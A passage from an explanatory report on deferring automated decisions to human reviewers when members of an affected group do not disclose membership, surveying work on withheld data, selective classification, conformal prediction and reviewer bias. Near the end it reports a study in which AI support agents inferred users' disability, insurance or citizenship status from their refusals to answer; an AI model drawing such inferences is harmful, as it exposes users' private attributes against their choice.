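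In the worked population, both guarantees hold when mostly lower-risk people disclose. People who disclose get more accurate decisions, and people who stay silent get exactly the decisions the automated system would have given them. The 200 errors among hidden members therefore violate neither guarantee. A better automated system would help these members, but more carefully designed reporting choices would not.

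An operator could also make silent people worse off by treating silence as evidence. *I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a health insurer with an optional fitness app. Three customers in New South Wales have the same basic plan. Two share their fitness scores, and their treatment costs $3,000 and $5,000. The third doesn't share a score, and that customer's treatment costs $64,000. An ordinary model could learn that people without a score are expensive and quote $64,000 to the next customer who doesn't share one.

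Leemann and colleagues argue that the estimate should be $24,000, the average for everyone with the same state and plan, whether or not they share. To get it, they copy each record that includes a score, delete the score from the copy, and train the model on both versions. In a test on criminal records, they hid some people's number of prior convictions. An ordinary model gave a favourable prediction to 33% of the people with a missing number, compared with 51% for a model that ignored prior convictions. With the added copies, the 33% rose to 51%.

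Using this correction in a routing rule could protect hidden members from the effects of other people's disclosures. In the worked population with 1,500 group members, disclosure by 40% of them led the rule to stop deferring silent cases. A corrected rule would use the average error rate for everybody, including people who disclosed, for silent cases. That average stays above the human's 8%, so the rule would keep deferring them. This would prevent 198 errors among hidden members but add 57 errors overall. With 1,000 members, the overall average is only 7.5%, so the correction would change nothing.

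### People who hide what would count against them

Applicants to US colleges can take two admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT, and report only the better result. A college that receives one score can't tell whether the applicant took only one test or is hiding a bad result on the other. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies how to train a classifier when people leave out whatever would hurt their chances.

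In their example, a college would like to accept anyone with a high SAT score, and anyone who took only the ACT and did well. But if it accepts a high ACT score by itself, applicants with a low SAT score and a high ACT score will hide the SAT and get in too. With the example's numbers, the college makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting both groups, so good applicants who took only the ACT lose their places because others could imitate them.

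Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if leaving something out can never turn a rejection into an acceptance. Economists call this incentive compatibility, because telling the truth is then in everyone's interest. They offer three ways to build such a classifier:

- MINCUT lists all the records that applicants could submit and the cost of misclassifying each one. It then finds the cheapest way to divide them into acceptances and rejections, without ever accepting a shortened record while rejecting the full one. If the college knows how common each kind of applicant is, no other classifier makes fewer errors.
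- HILL-CLIMBING trains several classifiers, each on a different set of features, and accepts anyone whom at least one of them accepts. Reporting more can only give an applicant more chances. The method retrains each classifier in turn on the people the others reject, until the results stop improving.
- Incentive-compatible logistic regression adds up points for each feature but never allows negative points. A missing feature scores zero, so hiding one can't raise the total.

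They compared these methods with ordinary ones on credit approval data from four countries. They removed 20% of the values at random, to represent information that is missing for innocent reasons, and balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for the Polish data, with numerical values grouped into categories:

| Method | Accuracy, 4 features, everyone honest | Accuracy, 4 features, people hide | Accuracy, all features, everyone honest | Accuracy, all features, people hide |
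|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression, gaps filled with typical values | 71.9% | 63.1% | 78.3% | 50.3% |
| MINCUT | 69.2% | 69.2% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| HILL-CLIMBING | 69.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| Incentive-compatible logistic regression | 69.8% | 69.8% | 77.3% | 77.3% |

With all the features, hiding made ordinary logistic regression no better than guessing, while the incentive-compatible version was only one point less accurate than ordinary logistic regression under honest reporting. MINCUT failed because few applicants had exactly the same combination of features as anyone in the training data. On the Australian data with four ungrouped features, hiding lowered the ordinary method's accuracy by only half a point. The typical values it filled in for hidden features counted against applicants, so they had little reason to hide anything.

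### When removing the incentive to hide works

These methods work if people hide a fact only because of its effect on the decision. A loan applicant with an old debt, for example, will reveal it if hiding it can't improve their chances. Krishnaswamy and colleagues also assume that the training data are honest and that people understand the classifier well enough to respond to it.

Hidden members usually stay silent for a different reason. If disclosure brings a more accurate human decision and can't hurt a person's chances, the routing rule already gives people a reason to disclose. Embarrassment and the fear that relatives will find out arise outside the classifier, so changing the classifier won't remove them. Where applicants fear a penalty, as many do in hiring, an employer could borrow the idea behind incentive-compatible logistic regression and ensure that disclosure can only raise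 a score. That would remove the fear of a penalty but not the other reasons for staying silent.

The college can also pressure applicants by treating a missing score as a bad sign. An operator can't sensibly treat silence that way, because about 94% of the people who stay silent in the worked population are non-members with nothing to disclose, and the rest are the people the system already treats worst. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own methods, which may hurt immigrants who have no credit history to report.

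Economic theory gives another reason to doubt that silence will end on its own. If investors assume that a silent company is worth the average, companies worth more than that will disclose. The average among the silent then falls, the next best companies disclose, and so on until only the worst are silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) adds a private cost of disclosure that varies between companies and may be related to the information they are withholding. A moderate cost doesn't always stop the process, because companies with enough to gain will still disclose. But if some companies face a prohibitive cost, others can hide among them, and investors can't tell why a given company is silent. Hidden members are likewise mixed in with non-members, who will never speak up.

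Recent work also relaxes the assumption that people know the rule. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study people who can't see the current classifier and respond to a mixture of earlier ones. Keeping the classifier secret can make the decision-maker's results worse. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), people know only a range of possible classifiers, and the decision-maker chooses the range to influence how they respond. An operator that wants disclosures would gain little from such ambiguity, because people have less reason to disclose if they don't know that disclosure leads to a human reviewer.

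*When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) comes closer to deferral by letting the classifier decline to decide. In one example, applicants' true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and those above zero are qualified. Exaggerating a score is worth the effort only up to one point. If the classifier accepts every score from zero up, unqualified applicants between −1 and 0 exaggerate and get in, so a quarter of all decisions are wrong. If it instead declines to decide on scores between −1 and 1, reaching the new threshold is no longer worth the effort for those applicants, so they stop exaggerating and their cases go undecided. If each undecided case counts as a fifth of an error, the total falls from 25 errors per hundred applicants to the equivalent of 5. But qualified applicants between 0 and 1 now have to exaggerate to be accepted, and any who report honestly are left undecided.

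In Alkarmi and colleagues' model, applicants gain nothing when the classifier declines to decide, which is why declining deters exaggeration. If a person reviews the undecided cases, a hidden member the classifier is unsure about could benefit a great deal from the same rule.

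## Deferral by model uncertainty instead of group membership

An operator could stop asking who belongs to the affected group and instead defer every case where the model's prediction is uncertain. Nobody would have to disclose their membership, so the rule could reach members who stay silent for any reason. The operator also wouldn't need to keep flags that could lapse or sensitive records that could leak. If Sasha's stutter makes the speech program's score uncertain, Sasha gets an assessor without mentioning the stutter. An applicant also gets one if noise from a passing train makes the score uncertain.

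Unlike the disclosure field, a confidence score can also distinguish between silent cases, so a hidden member can get a review even if the average silent case doesn't justify one.

In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied three models that predict whether a student on the learning platform Eedi will answer the next mathematics question correctly. They ran each model 100 times per prediction, switching off a random part of the network each time, and measured how much the results varied. They proposed handing the 20% of predictions that varied most to a teacher. For all three models, the deferral rate was between 19% and 22% among female students, male students and students who hadn't specified a gender, so this last group would have reached a teacher about as often as the others.

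This is limited evidence about an affected group, because the study gives no sign that the models work worse for one gender. Deferral was also only moderately good at catching errors. The models were wrong on about 28% of predictions, and the deferred predictions were wrong 1.45 to 1.60 times as often as the rest. Deferring a fifth of the predictions therefore caught 27% to 29% of the errors, compared with 20% for a random fifth. The weakest quarter of students had the lowest deferral rate, 16% to 17%. Mitton and colleagues find this reassuring, since the system doesn't send weak students to teachers by default. But if teachers judge better than the model, the weakest students benefit least from deferral.

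### From a confidence score to a deferral

A program that sorts applicants into "pass" and "fail" usually calculates a probability for each answer and gives the more probable one. That probability is the program's confidence. The operator decides what share of cases its staff can review, say 20%, runs the program on a sample of past cases, and sets a confidence threshold that 20% of them fall below. Any new case below the threshold goes to a person, who decides it. Setting the threshold this way requires neither group labels nor the right answers to the past cases.

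For the rule to help hidden members, the model's errors on their cases have to come with low confidence. Write *e* for the model's error rate among hidden members, *s* for the share of those errors that fall below the threshold, *d* for the share of hidden members' cases that the rule defers, and *h* for the human's error rate on those cases. After deferral, the error rate among hidden members is

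*e*(1 − *s*) + *d* · *h*

which is an improvement only if *e* · *s* is greater than *d* · *h*. In other words, the model must be wrong more often than the human on the particular cases it passes over.

Suppose the model is wrong on 30 of 100 hidden members, and human reviewers are wrong on 8% of whichever cases they review. In both columns below, the rule defers 40 of the 100.

| | Errors mostly unsure | Errors mostly confident |
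|---|---|---|
| Model's wrong answers deferred | 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Model's right answers deferred | 16 of 70 | 37 of 70 |
| Model's errors that remain | 6 | 27 |
| Human's errors on 40 cases | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Total errors | 9.2 | 30.2 |

Review coverage is 40% in both columns. Errors fall by more than two thirds in the first column. In the second, hidden members are very slightly worse off than with no deferral, because the reviewers spend their time on cases the model had already got right.

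Software could easily give Sasha the wrong score with high confidence. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and the program sends an applicant to an assessor only when its confidence is low, which happens for scores between 50 and 70. If a stutter lowers the score by five points, an applicant who deserves 62 gets 57 and goes to an assessor. If it lowers the score by 40 points, the same applicant gets 22 and is rejected without human review. The applicants whose scores are reduced most by the software's errors may therefore be the least likely to reach an assessor.

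### How abstention widened gaps between groups

Researchers also call a model with this kind of reject option a selective classifier. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested such models on five datasets, each with a shortcut that usually gives the right answer. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet. The researchers defined each group by the right answer and whether the shortcut was present, so a hospital couldn't record a patient's group before making the diagnosis.

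Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models answered fewer cases, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often gained much less. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the model had to name the hair colour, that group's accuracy fell because the model's more confident answers for the group were more often wrong. On three datasets, the group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the fifth, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered half the cases instead of all of them, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

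Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence when its answer is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. When a group's cases are arranged by margin, confident right answers are at the far right, confident errors at the far left, and doubtful cases near zero. A confidence threshold removes a band that extends equally far on both sides of zero, so accuracy on the remaining cases depends on the relative sizes of the two tails. Widening the band raises accuracy for a group the model usually gets right, because the right-hand tail is larger, and lowers it for a group the model usually gets wrong, because the left-hand tail is larger. They prove that for a broad family of symmetrical distributions, including the bell curve, deferral steadily raises accuracy if accuracy starts at 50% or more and steadily lowers it otherwise.

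Deferral can help one group less than another even when the model is right more than half the time on both. Suppose the margins follow bell curves of the same width, and the model is right on 70% of the affected group and 95% of everyone else. Deferring every case whose margin is within one standard deviation of zero sends 62% of the group and 26% of the others to review. Those cases include 79% of the model's errors on the group and 92% of its errors on the others. Among the cases the model still decides, the error rate drops from 30% to 17% for the group and from 5% to about 0.5% for the others, so the group's rate goes from six times the others' rate to about thirty times.

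But Jones and colleagues measured only the model's answers, not human decisions on the deferred cases. If humans get 8% of those cases wrong, the group is far better off overall. Its error rate falls to 11% and the others' to 2%, which shrinks the gap from 25 points to 9. So the gap can widen among automated decisions while narrowing overall, though the widening is still a warning about the people whose cases the model decides.

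This good result depends on the margins having a bell-shaped distribution. On the X-rays and a set of bird photographs, the model was right on more than half of the worst group, but the margins had a long tail of confident errors. As the model deferred more, that group's accuracy first rose and then fell.

Jones and colleagues also tried a training method that minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst. It brought the groups' accuracies close together before any deferral, and deferral then helped every group. The method requires a group label for each training example, though, and hidden members don't have one.

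### What later work has changed

The problem persists in newer models, but it now looks less uniform. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) examined three models that classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. The usual confidence score for these models is the gap between the match scores of the top two descriptions. With a threshold meant to automate 80% of cases, the automation rate for the least-automated group of bird photographs was 13 to 22 percentage points below average. The confidence score partly measured whether the background suited the bird.

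Using the best match's score alone cut that shortfall to between 4 and 6 points and raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second dataset of everyday objects in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and for one model it didn't reduce the shortfall at all. Sahoo and colleagues also compared each score with the usual one plus random noise. Pure noise defers every group equally but doesn't help find errors, so a score that evens out deferral no better than added noise is no improvement. For that same model on the second dataset, the best match's score did no better than added noise.

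An operator therefore has to test confidence scores on its own cases, and the test requires group labels even though the deferral rule doesn't. To get labels for group members who don't disclose, the operator needs a follow-up sample or outside volunteers.

Sahoo and colleagues prove that deferral rates are equal at every threshold only if the confidence score carries no information about group membership. Equal rates are appropriate when the model is equally accurate for both groups. If the model is wrong six times as often for one group, a useful score should lead to more deferrals for that group, and rates as even as those for gender on Eedi would be a bad sign.

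Others worry that deferral will fall too heavily on small groups, because a model with few examples of a group is unsure about its members. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes deciding such cases consistently with the larger groups that contain the small one, and abstaining only where the evidence rules out every fixed answer. That would spare people a needless delay if the small group resembles the larger one. But the software scores the speech of people who stutter differently from that of other applicants, so this approach could take away a review they need.

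*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) distinguishes the reasons why real selective classifiers fall short of ideal ones. One is ranking error, where the model misorders cases by reliability, as when a stutter leads it to reject someone with high confidence. The paper also warns that institutions could use uncertainty as an excuse to defer people they would rather not serve.

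### When a human decision is a disadvantage

That warning makes sense only if deferral can harm people. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that it can, and that it may be unlawful under UK law. In their setting, a person makes every decision and can normally see the model's prediction. "Selective abstention" withholds the prediction when the model is unsure, so the person decides unaided. In consumer credit, this would happen more often to applicants from groups with thin or patchy records. Two equally creditworthy people could go through different processes, and the one whose prediction was withheld would wait longer and depend more on which loan officer handled the application.

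The Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct discrimination, which is worse treatment because of a protected characteristic such as race or disability. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that an uncertainty threshold counts as direct discrimination, since uncertainty reflects data quality and model fit as well as who the person is. Indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, is more plausible. Such a rule is lawful only if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lender could give fewer wrong refusals as its aim, but it would need evidence that its unaided staff make fewer errors and that a milder measure, such as recalibrating the model, would not be enough.

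Sargeant and colleagues prefer "selective friction", in which the decision-maker sees every prediction, and uncertain predictions carry a yellow warning flag. They consider it legally safer because everyone goes through the same process, but they don't claim that it produces better decisions. Their two case studies, on credit and reoffending risk, are hypothetical. Research they cite found that most people who overrode an algorithm did no better than chance or favoured those who already had an advantage.

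The strength of this objection depends on how accurate the humans are. In the worked population, human review cuts a group member's average chance of a wrong decision from 30% to 8%, which is hard to call a disadvantage. If the humans were wrong on 35% of the group's cases, review would be a disadvantage. Friction also has a drawback for Sasha, because an assessor who sees the low score first may judge the answers more harshly, whereas an unaided assessor hears only the answers.

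UK public bodies also have a duty to investigate. In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased. The ruling didn't require proof that the software was biased. By that reasoning, a public body probably can't use the fact that its records don't identify hidden members as an excuse.

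Sargeant and colleagues see a further weakness in the cases where the model is confident. Staff who get a prediction without a warning may simply approve it, which effectively automates the decision. These cases include any confident errors about group members who have not disclosed.

### Reviewers with a one-sided queue

Deferral by uncertainty also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. The research on this effect concerns classes, which are the possible right answers, such as "healthy" and "ill". Classes differ from affected groups, whose members can belong to any class.

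In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of deferral system on chest X-rays in which the rarer of two diagnoses made up 3.21% of the training images. When the systems deferred about 10% of all images to a human, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with the rarer diagnosis. The results were similar for galaxies, hateful tweets and everyday photographs when the researchers removed examples of one class from the training data. A class made up more of the cases sent to a human when it was scarcer in training.

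They then asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth", without feedback. Some people got an even mixture, and for others nine pictures in ten were of one kind. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 72% in the even mixture and 62% where nearly all the pictures were smooth. People who saw mostly non-smooth galaxies did worse on the non-smooth ones instead. Average accuracy across all pictures was 75% with the even mixture and about 65% with either uneven one.

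This is the reverse of what happens to airport screeners, who tend to miss rare items. Pesenti and colleagues tentatively suggest that the cause is an effect known from multiple-choice exams, where a long run of the same answer makes people doubt themselves. In the uneven queues, the longer the run of identical answers, the more likely a change of answer was to be wrong.

The experiment didn't involve affected groups, but a similar queue could arise in hiring. If the speech program's uncertain cases are mainly good applicants who stutter, most of the recordings an assessor gets should pass. An assessor who expects to reject half of them may start rejecting good applicants to match that rate. If that raised the human error rate on these cases from 8% to 18%, review would still help group members, but the average benefit would fall from 22 percentage points to 12. Pesenti and colleagues suggest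 telling reviewers that their cases may be unevenly mixed, which takes almost no effort.

### A bias score for each hiring decision

An auditor can examine what would have changed a model's decision instead of how sure the model is. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, sets an applicant's sex, race and age to the values of the advantaged groups, leaves everything else unchanged, and scores the applicant again. The difference between the two scores is the bias score for that decision. An applicant counts as harmed if the software rejected them but would have accepted them after the change.

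Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest bias scores found 55% of the harmed candidates. Reviewing 5% chosen by group membership found 6%, about as many as a random 5% would contain. The test data had 14,653 decisions, of which 0.9%, or about 132, were harmful by this definition. So roughly 730 reviews would find 73 harmed candidates if chosen by bias score and 8 if chosen by group membership.

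The comparison overstates how well the method works, because the bias score and the definition of harm come from the same calculation. The audit computes each applicant's decision before and after the change, so it could list all 132 harmed candidates without any human review. The ranking also does little better than chance beyond the first few per cent of decisions. Reviewing the first 1% finds half of the harmed candidates, but finding 80% of them requires reviewing 34% of all decisions.

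The data are US census records in which an income above $50,000 stands in for a successful application, so harm here does not mean a wrong decision about somebody's ability. Barach trained the scoring model on inputs that included sex, race and age. An employer's own system may well exclude those inputs, and its bias would then come through other features, which would have to be specified for the audit.

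The method needs group data or inputs that stand in for it. If an applicant hasn't disclosed a disability, there is no entry to change, and the bias score is zero however badly the software has misjudged them. Sasha's employer might avoid this problem if the speech program scores pauses and repeated sounds separately. The employer could set both to typical values for every applicant, score everyone again, and send an assessor the cases where the decision changes. Applicants wouldn't have to disclose anything, but those who hesitate because they don't know the answer would also get a review. Barach's audit allows for such stand-ins but didn't test any for disability.

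One of Barach's comparisons supports deferring by uncertainty alone. When decisions were ranked by how close they came to the cut-off, with no group data, a decision that sex, race or age had changed ranked above an unchanged one 88% of the time. The figure was 96% for the bias score and 67% for group membership. Ranking by closeness works when bias moves an applicant's score slightly across the cut-off. It works less well when the shift is large, as for an applicant in Barach's worked example who scored 28.1 but would have scored 66.3 without the effect of sex, race and age.

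### A separate guarantee for people with missing fields

Confidence scores aren't guaranteed to be accurate, but conformal prediction can guarantee how often a range of predicted values will contain the true one. Suppose an insurer that predicts treatment costs sets aside some past cases and measures how far each prediction was from the true cost. It finds the distance that 90% of these errors fall within, say $2,000, including a small correction for the limited sample. It then gives each new customer a range from $2,000 below the prediction to $2,000 above it. If new customers come from the same population as the past cases, at least 90% of the ranges will contain the true cost, however poor the model is. For a yes-or-no decision, the method gives a set of answers instead of a range, and an operator can defer any case where the set contains both yes and no.

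The 90% is an average over everybody. People with gaps in their records are harder to predict, so a range of the same width misses the true value more often for them. Kong, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data*, treat this as a fairness question because a gap can be a clue to who a person is. Affluent people, for example, are often less likely to disclose their income. They want the 90% to hold separately for each pattern of missing fields.

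This is difficult when data are missing not at random. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2026) fills the gaps in the past cases with plausible values, then blanks out whichever fields the new person has left empty. It reweights the results, because past cases with a field blanked out may differ from people who really left it empty. The weights are estimated, and poor estimates weaken the guarantee. *Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) lets the width of the range depend on which fields are missing, without filling any in. It proves that, for any given field, at least 90% of ranges will be right among all the people who lack it. In a simulation where the data were missing not at random, the ranges were right for 91% to 94% of the people lacking each of six fields. On intensive care records, the method did worst on patterns of gaps that were very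 rare in the past cases.

A blank disclosure field is a missing field, so a method of this kind could guarantee a 90% success rate for silent people as a whole, even if the people most at risk are the most likely to stay silent. An operator then couldn't meet its target by serving disclosers well and silent people badly. But the failures could still fall on hidden members, whose field is blank like that of everyone with nothing to disclose. In the worked population with 40% disclosure, a 90% guarantee over 9,600 silent cases allows 960 failures. These could include all 600 hidden members and only 360 non-members, which would leave non-members with a 96% success rate.

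| Guarantee for silent cases | Failures allowed among 9,600 | Largest possible failure rate among 600 hidden members |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 960 | 100% |
| 95% | 480 | 80% |
| 99% | 96 | 16% |

When mostly lower-risk people disclose, the 90% guarantee would not produce reviews of doubtful cases. The model is already right on 93.2% of silent cases, so a single answer for each person meets the target and no set needs to contain both answers. Under a 99% guarantee, at least 554 of the 650 silent cases the model gets wrong would need a set with both answers. If the model is confident in its errors, the method can include them only by also giving both answers wherever the model is less confident, which could send most of the 9,600 silent cases to a human.

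## Routing designs compared on one population

An operator that can't see who belongs to the affected group can still choose cases without a disclosure for review in several ways. This section compares them on the worked population in which the people most at risk disclose least. It has 10,000 cases and 1,000 group members, of whom 400 disclose and 600 stay hidden. The model is wrong on 5% of non-members and 33.3% of hidden members, and a human is wrong on 8% of the cases they review. If the operator sends only disclosed cases to a human, there are 400 reviews and 682 errors, 232 of them in the affected group.

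Most of the alternatives keep that route and add reviews of silent cases. Reviewing all 600 hidden members would prevent 152 errors, and reviewing all 9,000 non-members would add 270. So if a design reviews a share *s* of hidden members and a share *f* of non-members,

total errors = 682 − 152*s* + 270*f*

errors in the affected group = 232 − 152*s*

Extra reviews therefore lower the total only if a hidden member is at least 1.8 times as likely to get one as a non-member (270 divided by 152). The formula assumes that a design finds lower-risk and higher-risk hidden members equally often.

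| Design | Total errors | Errors in the affected group | Reviews | What people must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 750 | 300 | 0 | Nothing |
| Review after disclosure only | 682 | 232 | 400 | Membership |
| Review everyone | 800 | 80 | 10,000 | Nothing |
| Disclosure, plus 600 random reviews | 689 | 223 | 1,000 | Nothing more |
| Three-answer form, hidden members decline to answer | 557 | 80 | 1,900 | An answer or a refusal |
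| Three-answer form, half of hidden members say "no" | 633 | 156 | 1,600 | An answer or a refusal |
| Three-answer form, all hidden members say "no" | 682 | 232 | 400 | An answer or a refusal |
| Disclosure, plus proxy inference | 618 | 141 | 1,660 | Nothing more, but the operator guesses |
| Disclosure, plus review unless clearly a non-member | 626 | 95 | 3,640 | Nothing more, but the operator guesses |
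| Disclosure, plus review on request | 575 | 215 | about 1,000 | That they want a review |
| Everybody discloses | 530 | 80 | 1,000 | Membership |

The last row is an ideal that no operator should expect to reach. The results for the form, proxy inference and requests depend on invented rates of answering, guessing and asking, so the order of the rows matters less than the factors that would change it.

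Reviewing everyone protects the group as well as full disclosure does, without requiring anyone to disclose. But it takes 10,000 reviews. Even if reviews were free, an operator would prefer reviewing everyone to disclosure alone only if they counted an error in the group as at least 1.8 times as bad as any other error.

### Random reviews

Random review selects hidden members and non-members at the same rate, so it can't pass the 1.8 test. If the operator sends 600 of the 9,600 silent cases to assessors, total errors rise by about seven, but the operator gets human decisions on cases that the disclosure rule would never have sent them.

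Those decisions need some care. Assessors would disagree with the model on about 82 of the 600 cases, although the model is wrong on only about 41, because assessors make mistakes too. If the decisions are yes-or-no and the two make their mistakes independently, an operator that knows its assessors' error rate can correct for this:

model's error rate = (disagreement rate − human error rate) / (1 − 2 × human error rate)

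A disagreement rate of 13.7% and a human error rate of 8% imply an error rate of 6.8%, which is the true rate for silent cases. Sending the 82 disagreements to a second assessor would help more. If that assessor's mistakes are also independent, the 600 cases would have about 10 errors instead of 48, and the total would fall to about 651. With this step, random review reduces errors, but it requires 82 more reviews. Assessors trained together will probably make some of the same mistakes, which would shrink the gain.

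The sample size depends on what the operator wants to know. With 600 reviews, the operator can place the model's error rate on silent cases between about 5% and 9%. Estimating it to within one percentage point would take about 1,900 reviews. But the operator can't learn much about hidden members from that average, so it also has to identify them in the sample. If assessors can't hear or see the condition, the operator has to ask people about it in confidence.

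A sample of 600 reviews will include about 37 hidden members. If the operator identifies them all and establishes the right decision in each case, it can estimate the model's error rate for them at roughly 18% to 48%. That range is too wide to plan staffing around, but it is enough to show that the model does worse than a human, whose error rate is 8%. A sample of 600 would show this about nineteen times in twenty, and a sample of 300 about four times in five, so an operator that only wants to know whether hidden members need help can start with a small sample.

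Random review can't stop after one sample, though. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) examines property assessments in Cook County, Illinois, where cheaper homes in the southern suburbs were assessed too high relative to expensive ones. Between 2017 and the next reassessment, that gap shrank by nearly a fifth while every assessed value stayed the same, because prices in cheaper neighbourhoods had risen faster. The people applying for jobs or loans can change in the same way while the model doesn't. Sixty random reviews a month would show such a change sooner than 600 once a year.

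A learned routing rule also needs some feedback on the types of case it would otherwise stop deferring. The algorithm in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* gets this feedback by assuming the worst accuracy that is plausible given the reviews so far, and deferring until the evidence improves. Here, the model's 6.8% on silent cases is so close to the human's 8% that the algorithm would need more than 10,000 reviews before it stopped deferring, and there are only 9,600 silent cases. A fixed random sample requires far fewer reviews and still provides some ongoing feedback.

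### Yes, no or prefer not to say

A form with three answers can separate people with nothing to disclose from people who would rather not say. Suppose the 400 disclosers answer "yes", 90% of non-members answer "no", and everyone else, including all 600 hidden members, chooses "prefer not to say".

That leaves 1,500 people who decline, 900 non-members and 600 hidden members. The model would get 45 of the non-members' cases and 200 of the hidden members' cases wrong, an error rate of 16.3%, so the best rule now defers them all. Human reviewers make 120 errors on these cases instead of the model's 245, which reduces total errors from 682 to 557. The whole affected group now reaches a human, including the members who declined to disclose. Preventing these 125 errors takes 1,500 extra reviews, or 12 per error, compared with about six per error for people who disclose.

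The form still does better than disclosure alone until about 56% of non-members decline to answer, with each additional 1,000 who decline adding 1,000 reviews and 30 errors. The gain is more sensitive to hidden members who answer "no". If half of the 600 hidden members do so, regardless of risk, their cases go back to the model and the total is 633 errors. If those 300 all come from the higher-risk half, the total is 653. Once fewer than about 107 of the 600 decline, the people who decline are mostly ordinary non-members, so the rule stops deferring them and the total returns to 682.

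This makes the wording of the form important. A hidden member who expects "prefer not to say" to lead to awkward questions will choose "no". If the form says that anyone who declines to answer gets a human decision and no follow-up questions, that member has less reason to choose "no". The design suits banks or public services better than American job applications, where employers can't use the answers for routing.

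### When a refusal is itself informative

Other people's answers can expose someone who refuses to answer. This follows from an argument now called unravelling, in which companies keep disclosing until only the worst are silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately set it out in 1981, and Bertomeu and colleagues build on it.

A cost of disclosing can stop the process early. Suppose four sellers have cars worth $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000, and each can show buyers an inspection report that costs $6,000. The owners of the two best cars show one. Buyers then pay $15,000 for a car without a report, the average value of the other two. The owner of the $20,000 car doesn't buy a report because that would leave only $14,000 after the inspection fee. Two cars therefore stay without a report, and buyers can't tell which is worth more.

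On the three-answer form, non-members have little to lose by answering "no", and each one who does makes a refusal more revealing. With a single disclosure box, 6% of silent people are hidden members. When 90% of non-members answer "no", 40% of the people who decline are hidden members. At 99%, the share is 87%, so declining is almost the same as disclosing. Hidden members can avoid this by falsely answering "no", which nobody can check, and they have more reason to do so as more non-members answer "no".

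Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin found in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (October 2026) that AI agents draw this kind of conclusion from refusals without being asked. They simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes taken from a US census respondent, and had each talk to a support agent over 80 sessions. The agent kept summaries it could consult later. After every fifth session, the researchers had the same model guess all 24 attributes from the summaries.

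In runs where the simulated users avoided stating any attribute, users with a disability declined to discuss disability 12 percentage points more often than users without one. After a refusal, the agent's next guess became correct more often for users who had a disability and less often for those who didn't, a difference of 21 points. The difference was 33 points for lacking health insurance and 30 for not being a citizen. So after a refusal, the agent tended to guess that the user had the sensitive attribute, whether or not they did. A language model played the users, and the study's pilot with eight people was too small to show how often real users would refuse.

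The operator of a form can limit the damage by deleting the answer after using it for routing, so that no later system learns from it, and by keeping assessors from knowing why a case reached them. Adding 600 random cases from people who answered "no" would make the reason easier to hide, because assessors could no longer assume that a case without a disclosure came from someone who had declined. These cases would add about 18 errors and also serve as the random sample. The most effective remedy Kaneko and colleagues found was also on the agent's side. They instructed the agent not to state, presuppose or ask users to confirm personal attributes, which reduced correct guesses to about the level of an agent without memory and kept most of the improvement in the agent's answers.

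### Proxy inference

An operator could instead guess who is hidden and review the people it flags. A flagged batch in which a share *p* are hidden members has a model error rate of

0.05 + 0.283*p*

because the model's error rate is 28.3 points higher for hidden members than for non-members. Review reduces errors when this exceeds 0.08, which requires *p* to be above about 10.6%. That is a low bar. Hidden members are already 6.25% of silent cases, so even a weak proxy could clear it. If each review costs as much as 0.02 errors, the required share rises to 17.6%.

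The share of hidden members that the batch must contain also depends on which ones the proxy finds. If it finds only those in the lower-risk half, where the model is wrong 20% of the time, they must make up 20% of the batch. If it finds only those in the higher-risk half, 8.6% is enough. A proxy trained on people who disclosed will mostly find hidden members who resemble them, and in this population those are the lower-risk ones.

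A proxy that flags 60% of hidden members and 10% of non-members would flag 1,260 people, of whom 360 (29%) belong to the group. Reviewing them would reduce total errors to 618 and errors in the group to 141. The operator would also have wrongly marked 900 people as likely to be disabled or ill, and correctly marked 360 who had chosen not to say so.

Proxies are better for picking cases than for measuring bias. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) is about testing whether platforms show job and housing ads to some groups more than others. Auditors often lack data on people's race and infer it from surname and address, which is known to misclassify many people. The paper shows that an audit that ignores these errors can miss real bias, especially if the bias or the sample is small. The same problem occurs in the worked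 population, where the model is wrong on 13.1% of flagged people and 5.8% of the other silent people. The operator therefore sees a gap of about 7 points when the true gap is 28 points.

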